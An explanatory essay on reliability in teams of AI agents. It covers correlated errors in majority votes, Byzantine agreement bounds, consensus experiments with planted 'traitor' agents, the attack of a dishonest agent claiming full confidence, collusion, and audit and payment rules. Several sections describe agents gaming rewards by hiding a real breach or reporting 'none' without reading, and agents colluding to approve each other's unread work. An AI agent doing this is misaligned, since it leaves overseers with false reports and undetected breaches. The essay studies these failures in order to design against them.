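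In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge how pairs of statements relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. On one set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel scored 72%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have scored about 94%.

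Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the right answer, and chose a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 7% of the shortfall, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, which can miss sentences that are easy for people but hard for every model.

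*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. This benchmark is closer to the contracts job and uses newer models. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*SLMJury* found almost no gain from having panels of small models make yes-or-no judgements. The best of its ten three-model juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

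| Task | Models voting | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between statements, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between statements, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Yes-or-no judgements (*SLMJury* (2026)) | 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% |

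Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. Their 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. Voting is a reasonable choice for a company that doesn't know which model is best for its contracts. But if the company has a few hundred contracts with known answers, it can use them to find a strong model and then run that model alone, with a fifteenth as many calls.

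At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' inference that the models collectively know the answers, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A coordinator may accept unanimous votes and send only split votes to a person. With five independent agents, each wrong 20% of the time, a unanimous answer is wrong only 0.1% of the time. If a common cause makes all five give the same answer half the time, a unanimous answer is wrong 15% of the time. The majority answer in a split vote is then more reliable, wrong 9% of the time, because split votes occur only when the common cause is absent.

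Real agreement is less misleading than that. In Kohli's first set, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, well above the panel's 72% overall. Independent judges would have been right on 99.99% of them. A unanimous "no breach" on the contracts would therefore deserve more trust than a split vote, but not enough to skip checking when a missed breach is expensive.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly can give an even weaker signal. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, in runs of 50 answers to the same question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of runs. The majority answer in those runs was wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than the 52% across all its runs. Agreement was more informative for the smaller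 GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answers were wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% when at least 80% of its answers matched.

Ding also checked whether models from different companies share these errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. The check was small, and Ding warns that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer.

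### Making the voters less alike

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to vary the agents, but it helps very little. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, using three prompt styles and five programming languages. They then calculated the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of five programs written with the same prompt style achieved 42% of the expected gain, and groups with mixed styles achieved 44%. Kohli's effective number of votes also stayed at about two across three prompts and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

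Groups gain more when they combine different models. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups from at least two models. Yet the single-model groups were right more often, solving 94% of problems against 91%, probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening and so supplied more of the single-model groups. Diversity is therefore a poor reason to add a weak model to a strong one.

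Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs on HELM, and about seven points more often on the other leaderboard. In the Colombian law tests, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

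Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to contradict Kim, Garg and colleagues, but the studies used different measures. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests, while Kim, Garg and colleagues checked whether two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option. It isn't clear which result applies to contracts, where the agents miss some clauses and misread others.

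Choosing models by their measured errors would be better, but it requires tasks with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a substitute that doesn't need known answers. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions, because two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. They compared 38 models on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where zero means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers alone did not predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou found an association across pairs of models, but did not test whether choosing models this way improves a vote.

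Agents could also differ in the evidence they see, in their tools or in their methods. Five agents that read only a master agreement will all report a cap that an amendment has removed, whichever models they use, so the coordinator has to give at least one of them the amendment. If a scanning error has turned "uncapped" into "capped", an agent that reads the page image may notice the error, but four agents reading the extracted text cannot. A simple program that searches for words such as "unlimited" will also make mistakes, but probably not the same ones as a language model. The experiments in this section gave every voter the same questions or specification, so they don't show how much independence different evidence would restore.

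### Where voting works well

Voting works much better when wrong answers rarely match. Suppose five agents each extract a number, such as the size of the cap, and no two wrong agents give the same number. The right answer then wins if at least two agents find it. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, the right answer fails to win outright only 0.7% of the time, compared with 5.8% when there are just two possible answers. Mistakes in copying or arithmetic may rarely match, but misreadings of a phrase like "except as set out in Schedule 3" probably match more often, because several agents can easily make the same one.

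The coordinator can stop collecting votes once the remaining ones cannot change the result, as when three of five agents have given the same answer. Ding simulated a similar rule on repeated answers from one model, which stopped as soon as there was a clear consensus. The rule used 60% fewer answers and was wrong equally often. The coordinator can therefore use agreement to decide when to stop, even when agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

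If the coordinator can test answers, it needs only one right answer, not a majority. In the example with easy and hard clauses, a majority of five agents is wrong 19.2% of the time, but a perfect test would reduce the error to 2.9%, the rate at which all five are wrong together. Programs come closest to allowing a perfect test because the coordinator can run them, but real tests can miss errors. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 programs had passed 200 tests, and 21 of them still failed later.

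Comparing two programs can also reveal faults when the right answer isn't known, since at least one program is wrong if their outputs differ. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which used two separately written programs to control some of the moving surfaces on its wings. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the aircraft relied on backup procedures. Such a comparison works without determining which program is right, but it can't detect a fault that both programs share.

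The coordinator can also change how many votes it requires. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to choose a threshold when false alarms and misses are not equally harmful. For the contracts, a miss is usually worse, so the coordinator might flag a contract if any one of five agents reports a breach. If each agent independently misses a breach 20% of the time, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. With the common cause from earlier, all five miss it 10% of the time. The rule also causes more false alarms. If each agent independently flags 5% of clean contracts by mistake, the team flags about 224 of 990 clean contracts, while a majority vote flags about one.

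### Paying agents to agree

A coordinator that can't check the answers might reward each agent whose answer matches the majority. This rewards agents for predicting the other agents' answers, which may be wrong.

Suppose one of five agents finds a real breach of a kind that each of the others spots only 30% of the time, independently. If the agent reports the breach, it gets paid only if at least two of the other four report it too:

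$$1 - (0.7)^4 - 4(0.3)(0.7)^3 \approx 35\%$$

If the agent reports "no breach", it gets paid as long as at least two of the others also say "no breach", which happens 92% of the time. It is therefore much more likely to be paid if it hides what it found, however certain it is about the breach.

The agent could also skip the reading. If one contract in a hundred contains a breach and the other agents report honestly, with few false alarms, an agent that always answers "no breach" will match the majority on about 99% of the contracts. If all five agents do this, they all get paid for every contract and the company never learns of a breach. No agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, since it would have to do the reading and would lose its payment whenever it reported a breach.

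Kim, Garg and colleagues measured a similar bias when they scored models against another model's answers instead of the official ones. The scoring model gave credit for errors it shared, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. The study did not reward models for their scores, so the claim that agents would learn to hide unusual findings is still an inference from the payment rule. Agents could hide findings without communicating, so a ban on collusion (covered in "Rewards and audits for workers with their own goals") would not prevent it.

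## Reaching agreement when some agents may send anything

A majority vote works when everyone trusts one coordinator to collect and count the votes. Some teams have no such coordinator, for example when several firms contribute agents and no firm will accept another's count. Each agent then has to count the votes itself, and a faulty agent can send "breach" to half the agents and "no breach" to the other half. As a result, two honest agents can reach different majorities even though both count correctly.

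A faulty coordinator can cause the same problem. It might tell ten agents that a cap of a hundred times the contract's value counts as a cap, and tell the other ten that it doesn't. Even if all twenty agents then did their work perfectly, the pooled list would combine results based on two different rules.

### The Byzantine generals problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In a team of agents, the commander is whichever member has a value to pass on, and the lieutenants are the members that act on it.

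Three agents cannot solve the problem if one may be a traitor. Suppose a coordinator C instructs agents A and B, which then compare notes. C tells A "it counts", but B reports that C said "it doesn't count". A knows that either C or B is lying but can't tell which. If B is the liar, A has to obey C, because loyal agents must follow a loyal coordinator. A receives the same messages if C is the liar, so it will obey C in that case too. By the same reasoning, B obeys whatever C told it. A lying C can therefore make A and B act differently by giving them different instructions.

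Adding a fourth member, D, solves the problem. A, B and D each tell the other two what C said, then follow the majority of the three values they hold, or an agreed default if there is no majority. If C is the liar, the other three relay its messages honestly, so they all hold the same three values and reach the same result. If D is the liar, A still follows C's real instruction because it hears it from both C and B.

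In general, *n* members can guarantee agreement despite *f* Byzantine members only if

$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

This is the limit that Treaster cites, which allows six Byzantine agents in a team of 20.

Many practical protocols rely on overlapping groups. With four members and one possible traitor, a value becomes final once three members approve it. Requiring all four would let the traitor block every decision by staying silent. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. An honest member approves only one value, so two conflicting values can't both become final. With three members, groups of two might share only the traitor, which could approve both values. In general, with *n* members and up to *f* traitors, each group has *n* − *f* members and any two groups share at least *n* − 2*f*. That overlap must exceed *f* to guarantee an honest member, which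 requires *n* to be greater than 3*f*.

Agreement also takes time. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a proof that exact agreement needs at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages when up to *f* agents may be traitors. For 20 agents with six possible traitors, that is seven rounds, or 2,660 messages if every agent writes to every other in each round. Ordinary software can relay these in moments, but if a language model writes each one, the exchange would take much longer and the tokens would cost money.

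Signatures can relax the bound. If C signs its instructions, B can't misreport them, and if C signs two conflicting instructions, A and B can compare them and see that C is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable messages the generals can tolerate any number of traitors. But this requires a known limit on how long messages take, so that everyone knows when to stop waiting for another signed order. When delays are unpredictable, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli note in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), a third of the members can still either block a decision by going silent or split the group by sending conflicting messages.

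A company that runs all 20 agents itself can often avoid the problem by letting them communicate only through a log that they all read. No agent can then tell different things to different agents. The log has to be trustworthy, but it is a small program, which is easier to make trustworthy than 20 language models.

### Agreement on a false value

*The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of University of Rochester lecture slides, lists three requirements for consensus. Every correct member eventually decides (termination), they all decide on the same value (agreement), and a correct member proposed that value (validity). A "correct" member is one that follows the protocol, even if the value it proposes is false. If four agents all miss the same uncapped liability and propose "no breach", a protocol that meets all three requirements will still deliver "no breach" to all of them.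 Byzantine agreement therefore does not prevent correlated errors, which also weaken voting.

An agent that misreads a contract but relays every message faithfully does not threaten agreement. kirancodes.me's *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a blog post by a verification researcher, treats agents that misunderstand a request as Byzantine and concludes that agreement is impossible if about a third or more of them do so. This goes too far. The bound says that a third of the members *can* prevent agreement if they behave in the worst possible way, and agents that are merely confused may not. (The post also gives the bound as *n* > 3*f* + 1, which would require five members for one traitor when four are enough.)

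### When messages have no time limit

The four-member solution assumes that every message arrives within a known time, so an agent that stays silent longer must be faulty. Without such a limit, an agent can't tell a slow agent from a crashed one, which was the coordinator's problem with the missing twentieth list. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that without this limit, every deterministic protocol for agreeing on a yes-or-no value may run for ever if even one agent might crash, even when no agent sends false messages.

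Suppose three agents decide by majority whether to notify a supplier. A votes yes, B votes no, and nothing arrives from C. If A and B wait and C has crashed, they will never decide. If they settle on no without C, they may contradict it, because C may only be slow and may already have counted A's yes with its own and decided to notify the supplier. They could add a round to check what C has decided, but a message in that round can be late too. The proof shows that an unlucky order of deliveries can keep any such protocol undecided.

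The kirancodes.me post uses this theorem and the Byzantine bound to argue against the expectation that the next generation of models will solve coordination. Agents that build one program from a vague request have to settle on a single reading of it, and the post argues that this is a consensus problem however clever the agents are. This is right as a claim about guarantees, because an agent can act only on the messages it has, and even a very intelligent agent can't distinguish two situations that produce the same messages.

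But designers can change the conditions that make agreement impossible. kirancodes.me describes two ways to do this:

- With timeouts, a protocol can keep its decisions consistent however late messages are, and finish once delays stay within some limit. A long disruption then costs time, not correctness.
- With a failure detector, agents get reports on which colleagues are still alive. On a shared machine, an agent could look at the list of running processes, which shows no more than a heartbeat does.

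Randomness is another way around the problem. If four undecided agents each flip a fair coin every round, the probability that all four match in a given round is one in eight. The chance that they have never matched is 7% after 20 rounds and 0.1% after 50. A real protocol also has to let the agents recognize that they match, but it too could in principle run forever, with probability zero. A language model's own randomness isn't a substitute for these coin flips, because the proof depends on where in the protocol the flips occur.

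The post also rejects a supervisor that makes the choices, because merging one agent's decision can force others to discard work. This wastes effort but doesn't make agreement impossible, and a supervisor can avoid much of the waste by making the main choices before work starts. More capable agents would also help, because they would misread fewer requests and crash less often. They wouldn't change the bound, but they would make a team less likely to reach it.

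### Agents that negotiate in text

Experiments so far suggest that agents fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, it sent everyone a number and a short justification, read the others' messages, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

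No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. Even so, only 41.6% of the groups without traitors reached a valid agreement.

| Groups without traitors | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned of possible traitors | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

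The larger model did much better, so a frontier model might well do better still. The warning about traitors made agreement less likely and roughly doubled the time it took, even though there were none. Berdoz and colleagues describe the other prompt as omitting any reference to traitors, but the version they print tells agents that there are none. The experiment therefore compared a warning with a reassurance, and a prompt that didn't mention traitors might produce results somewhere in between.

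They then added one to four traitors to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The success rate collapsed with even one traitor. The traitors rarely got the group to settle on an invalid result. Most failures, with or without traitors, were stalls in which the agents ran out of rounds. A stall is a failure of liveness, and it is less dangerous than a false agreement because the coordinator can detect that the group reached no decision.

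Neither impossibility result explains these stalls. The simulator delivered every message in every round, and traitors had to send everyone the same message, which makes the task easier than the one facing the generals. Without traitors, a simple program would finish in one round, because every agent sees every number and could take the smallest. But the agents had to work out a procedure by talking, and 16 agents who are all willing to change their numbers can keep changing them without reaching agreement. The results are evidence about improvised negotiation by small models, not about proven protocols. Each configuration had only 25 runs, and the paper reports 600 runs without traitors, although its 12 configurations would make 300.

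Anand and Pappas tested what happens when a program does part of the work. They used an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, in groups of 15 honest agents plus a varying number of traitors. The bound allows up to seven traitors with 15 honest agents, but agreement often failed with far fewer. Groups with two traitors succeeded in 80%, 10% and 0% of trials as the model's randomness setting increased. With six or more traitors, allowing 30 rounds instead of ten didn't help.

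The remedy was a filter from the 1980s that sorts the proposals and removes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest before an honest agent sees them. If seven agents propose 0, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 50 and *f* is 1, each honest agent sees only 20 to 24. With this filter, groups agreed in nearly 100% of trials. It also worked when Anand and Pappas set *f* to 6 and the true number of traitors was 0, 2 or 4, so a coordinator needs only an upper limit on the number of traitors. Even without traitors, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100% in ten trials, presumably because it left the agents less to disagree about.

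The filter kept working with more traitors than the bound allows, but this doesn't refute the bound. The traitors had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values, and they hadn't been told about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that traitors could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range.

In practice, agents should supply only the proposals, and ordinary code should handle the agreement. This is straightforward when the proposals are numbers, such as the size of a liability cap, because the code can remove the highest and lowest. It is harder when they are written findings, which have no such order.

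### Weighting answers by confidence

Several systems try to select the best-founded answer, even if another is more popular. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, in which every answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. If one agent says "breach" with a confidence of 0.95 and six say "no breach" with 0.6, the group chooses "breach".

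Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. In the simpler version, the agent states its confidence as a number. In the other, a small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is right. With six of seven agents faulty (85.7%), the classifier version chose the right answer to every question. When all the agents could communicate directly, every agent ended up with the right answer.

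A fault rate of 85.7% is far above one-third, but the "Byzantine" agents in these tests were only weaker models trying to answer correctly. In the simple version, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the faulty agents and GPT-4o mini the honest one. The faulty agents followed the protocol, reported their real confidence and told everyone the same thing, whereas the one-third bound also covers members that do none of these. Every question also had a right answer, so the group could succeed by finding the one agent that had it. The result is closer to the case in the previous section where the coordinator can test answers and needs only one to be right.

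The tests were also small, with ten questions per task. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the strong model tended to get right and the weak one wrong. Even so, in the simple version's maths test with direct communication, 70% of the agents were right before they exchanged anything. If the six supposedly faulty agents had always been wrong, that figure would have been below 15%, so most of them were answering correctly. On a test of safety judgements, the simple version raised the share of agents that were right only from 26% to 30%, and in some network layouts the share fell.

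A dishonest agent can defeat the simple version by claiming a confidence of 1. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this attack on groups of seven and proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the receiver judges each answer and ignores the sender's claims about it. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own. It discards up to a set number of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, then revises its answer after reading the rest. The table shows how often the strong honest agents were right before and after six rounds in which everyone could write to everyone.

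| Strong model and task | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| GPT-5, common-sense questions | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition mathematics | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single dishonest agent caused the damage in the first two rows. GPT-5.6 Sol faced three dishonest agents, and its collapse shows that a strong model doesn't protect a group whose members are told to trust the most confident agent. The classifier version of CP-WBFT should be harder to fool, since an agent can't simply announce what its activations contain. But someone the group trusts would have to read those activations, and an outside firm may not allow that.

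Lee and colleagues show that SAC limits the damage, but the table does not show that it beats a plain vote. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, all four honest agents were right on every question before the discussion began, so a majority vote among the seven would have been right every time, compared with 93% for SAC. SAC also needs 91 model calls for seven agents and six rounds, while a vote needs seven. SAC would be more useful where right answers start in the minority, as long as the agents can recognize them. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may discard the right answers, and agents that share a blind spot will score the same wrong answer highly.

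### Scoring without a leader

In many Byzantine protocols, a leader proposes a value and the other members vote on it. Each faulty leader wastes a round, and even an honest leader can win approval for a mediocre answer while better ones go unread. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a leaderless system in which one group of agents answers the question and another group scores every answer on five criteria. A formula then combines the evaluators' scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. One extreme score moves this point much less than it would move an average.

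On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo estimates that leader-based voting would have done so 64 or 50 times, depending on the majority required, but did not run those votes. The estimates assume an unlucky case in which the leader proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, so the typical gain is probably smaller. DecentLLMs has a clearer advantage in speed. It reached agreement in about 221 seconds however many agents were faulty, while the leader-based methods took longer with each additional faulty leader.

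DecentLLMs needs an honest majority in both groups rather than two-thirds. This is compatible with the bound because its agents sign their messages and its network has a known maximum delay. In one test, Jo added dishonest evaluators that gave full marks to a planted answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators, the system withstood six dishonest ones but chose the planted answer when there were seven.

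A simpler formula, the median of the 15 total scores, would have resisted the attack because the seven dishonest evaluators were still a minority. The honest evaluators gave the planted answer at most 39 points out of 100 and gave each of the two best answers, both of which were right, at least 66. The median would therefore have been 39 for the planted answer and 66 for each of the other two. Honest scores can also mislead without any attack, and in the same example a wrong answer ranked above two right ones.

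### Members that want a particular outcome

All these agents either tried to help or tried to disrupt. A rational agent may instead want the group to agree on the value it prefers. *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2012) shows how such an agent can exploit a standard protocol. Agents 1, 2 and 3 propose the values 1, 2 and 3, and each prefers its own. For two rounds, they exchange every value they have seen, and then they choose the smallest.

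Suppose agent 1 sends its value to agent 2 and crashes before sending it to agent 3. Agent 2 should pass the value on, and both survivors would then choose agent 1's value. If agent 2 selfishly withholds it, they both choose agent 2's value instead. Agent 2 risks nothing by trying this, because if agent 1 hasn't crashed, agent 2 finds out in time and chooses agent 1's value like everyone else. The agents still agree if only agent 2 does this, but if agent 3 also withholds agent 1's value because it prefers agent 2's, one of them can end up choosing agent 1's value and the other agent 2's.

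Bei and colleagues designed a protocol that resists any two colluding members, and a randomized one that resists any number up to *n* − 1. Both fail if the colluders can exchange private messages after each round. With such messages, no protocol can resist even two colluders if one member may crash. Private messages seem hard to rule out among AI agents, because a firm that runs two of the agents can pass information between them at any time.

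In *TRAP*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021) consider agents that profit from breaking the agreement. Suppose the agents keep a shared record of who has earned the fee for each contract. A coalition could collect the fee twice by making half of the honest agents record one payee and the other half record another. The usual case is a blockchain, where such a split lets people spend the same coins twice.

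TRAP rewards members of the coalition for betraying it. Every member pays a deposit in advance and signs its messages.

1. The coalition sends conflicting signed messages, and two groups of honest members reach conflicting provisional decisions.
2. Some rational members of the coalition withhold their support in a final phase, so neither decision takes effect.
3. They collect the conflicting signatures, which prove the fraud, and reveal them.
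4. The protocol rewards one of these betrayers, chosen at random, from the deposits of the rest of the coalition, and the group settles on a single decision.

With *k* rational and *t* Byzantine members, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that this works if

$$n > \max\left(\tfrac{3}{2}k + 3t,\ 2(k+t)\right)$$

If *k* is 4 and *t* is 1, the two expressions equal 9 and 10, so the group needs 11 members. If all five faulty members were treated as Byzantine, it would need 16.

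| Rational (*k*) | Byzantine (*t*) | Members needed with TRAP | Members needed if all count as Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 19 | 28 |

(The paper's own example is a group of seven with one rational and two Byzantine members. By its formula that group needs eight. Seven are enough for two rational members and one Byzantine.)

The saving depends on how much the rational members could gain. TRAP assumes that they deviate only to profit from a disagreement, that the coalition's total gain has a known limit, and that the rational members share the gain equally. If four of them could make £100,000 from a disagreement, each would get £25,000, so the reward for betraying the coalition has to exceed that. The deposits of the coalition's other four members fund the reward, so each deposit must be more than £6,250. If several members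 might betray the coalition at once, the reward may need to be larger, since only one of them gets it.

If somebody outside the group offers a rational member more than the reward, it has no reason to betray the coalition. In their later ZLB paper, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli themselves note that the TRAP result holds only while the members' gains stay within the assumed limit. That paper classifies faulty members by what they do, which avoids guessing at motives. With *t* Byzantine members, *d* that send conflicting messages and *q* that only stall or crash, a group can reach agreement if

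$$n > 3t + d + 2q$$

A group that includes one Byzantine member and four that send conflicting messages needs at least eight members. If the four stall instead, it needs at least 12. The group can be smaller in the first case because conflicting signatures let the protocol identify and expel the members responsible, whereas a stalled agent leaves no proof.

For AI agents, TRAP's assumption fits a firm that puts up the deposit and collects the profit. It doesn't fit an agent that follows a hidden instruction or an unknown trained goal. Such an agent is Byzantine and belongs in *t*. If four of these agents are misclassified as rational in a group of 11 that has one other Byzantine member, the group has five Byzantine members but can withstand only three.

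## Rewards and audits for workers with their own goals

In the contracts job, an outside firm paid per contract gains if its agent reports "none" without reading the contract. To prevent this, the coordinator can check some of the work and base payment on the results.

### Making honest work the best choice

In their BAR model, Aiyer and colleagues sort workers into Byzantine, altruistic (honest) and rational ones. When all the workers are Byzantine or honest, a protocol only has to provide safety and liveness whatever the Byzantine ones do. *BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, adds the requirement that the protocol give rational workers a reason to follow it.

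The usual test is whether following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no worker can gain by changing only its own strategy. This test is fairly weak because a job may have one equilibrium in which everybody reads and another in which nobody does, and because it doesn't cover workers that change strategy together.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, extended the test to coalitions. A set of strategies is *k*-resilient if no member of a coalition of up to *k* workers can do better, even when the whole coalition deviates. A separate condition, *t*-immunity, requires that up to *t* Byzantine members can't lower anyone else's payoff, whatever they do. Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, combine the two ideas, which together define (*k*,*t*)-robustness:

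$$u_i(\tau_T,\ \sigma_{\text{rest}}) \ \ge\ u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every worker } i \text{ outside } T$$

$$u_i(\tau_K,\ \tau_T,\ \sigma_{\text{rest}}) \ \le\ u_i(\tau_T,\ \sigma_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for at least one worker } i \text{ in } K$$

$u_i$ is worker *i*'s payoff, σ means following the protocol and τ means doing anything else. *T* is any set of up to *t* Byzantine workers, and *K* is any separate coalition of up to *k* rational ones. The first line is the immunity condition. The second means that a coalition can't make all its members better off by deviating, whatever the Byzantine workers do.

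Abraham and colleagues' wording is stricter, because it rules out a gain for any member of the coalition. It suits AI agents better because a firm that runs the whole coalition would let one agent lose £1 if another gained £5.

Simple payment rules can fail either condition. If the company pays its 20 agents only when every list passes inspection, one Byzantine agent can cost the other 19 their fees, so the rule isn't 1-immune. Suppose instead that agents inspect each other's lists in pairs, and each earns its fee when its partner approves. Two agents can both gain by agreeing to skip the reading and approve each other's lists, so the rule isn't 2-resilient.

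Often no set of strategies is robust. Reynouard and colleagues describe employees who choose between two servers. The slow server is worth 1 to each user. The fast one is worth 2, but it crashes and is worth nothing if more than, say, ten people connect. If ten employees use the fast server, a single Byzantine colleague can crash it by joining. If everyone stays on the slow server, any one employee can gain by switching.

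Their alternative, the BAR Nash equilibrium, is less demanding. Each rational worker assumes that the Byzantine ones will do whatever hurts it most, and the strategies only have to ensure that no rational worker gains by deviating alone. With one Byzantine employee, nine rational ones can use the fast server and leave a place free. Such equilibria exist in a large class of games, but they do not protect against collusion.

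### How often to audit

Suppose reading a contract costs the firm *c*, the fee is *R*, and the firm pays a penalty *P* (and loses the fee) if an audit shows that its agent skipped the reading. The coordinator audits each report with probability *q*. An agent that reads the contract earns *R* − *c* with or without an audit. An agent that skips it earns *R* if there is no audit and loses *P* if there is one. Honest work therefore pays at least as well when

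$$R - c \ \ge\ (1-q)R - qP \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \ \ge\ \frac{c}{R+P}$$

If reading costs £1 and the fee is £2, the coordinator has to audit 10% of reports with a penalty of £8, or 50% with no penalty. At these rates the firm earns the same on average whether or not it does the reading, so the coordinator should audit slightly more. A larger penalty reduces the number of audits needed, but only if the coordinator can collect it, so the firm might have to deposit £8 for each £2 contract.

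Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*, derive the same threshold for people who rent out computing time over the internet. They assume that each task has one right answer, that workers never make honest mistakes, and that a worker who skips the task has almost no chance of guessing the answer.

The coordinator also has to commit to the audit rate. If every agent is honest, auditing wastes money, so a coordinator that can change the rate during the job will be tempted to stop, and workers will again gain by skipping the work. When a coordinator and a single worker both choose freely, the equilibrium includes some audits and some cheating. If an audit costs £1, the fee is £2 and accepting a wrong answer costs £48, the worker cheats 1/(2 + 48) = 2% of the time. A program that picks reports to audit at random,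 at a rate nobody can change during the job, avoids this problem.

### An agent that reports "none" without reading

The assumption about guessing doesn't hold for the contracts job. If one contract in a hundred has a breach, an audit that rereads a single contract will confirm a report of "none" 99% of the time, even if the agent read nothing.

Let *d* be the chance that an audit exposes an agent that skipped the reading. The threshold becomes

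$$q \ \ge\ \frac{c}{d\,(R+P)}$$

With *d* = 1% and an £8 penalty, the required audit rate is 1,000%, so even auditing every contract would not deter skipping. If only 10% of contracts were audited, the penalty would have to be £998 on a £2 fee to deter it.

Auditing whole batches works better. An agent with 50 contracts earns its firm £100, and reading them costs the firm £50. About 39.5% of batches contain at least one breach, so rereading a batch has about a 39.5% chance of exposing an agent that read nothing. With a £400 penalty per batch, the coordinator has to audit about 25% of batches to make skipping the reading unprofitable. With no penalty, the required rate is 127%, so skipping is more profitable even if the coordinator rereads every batch.

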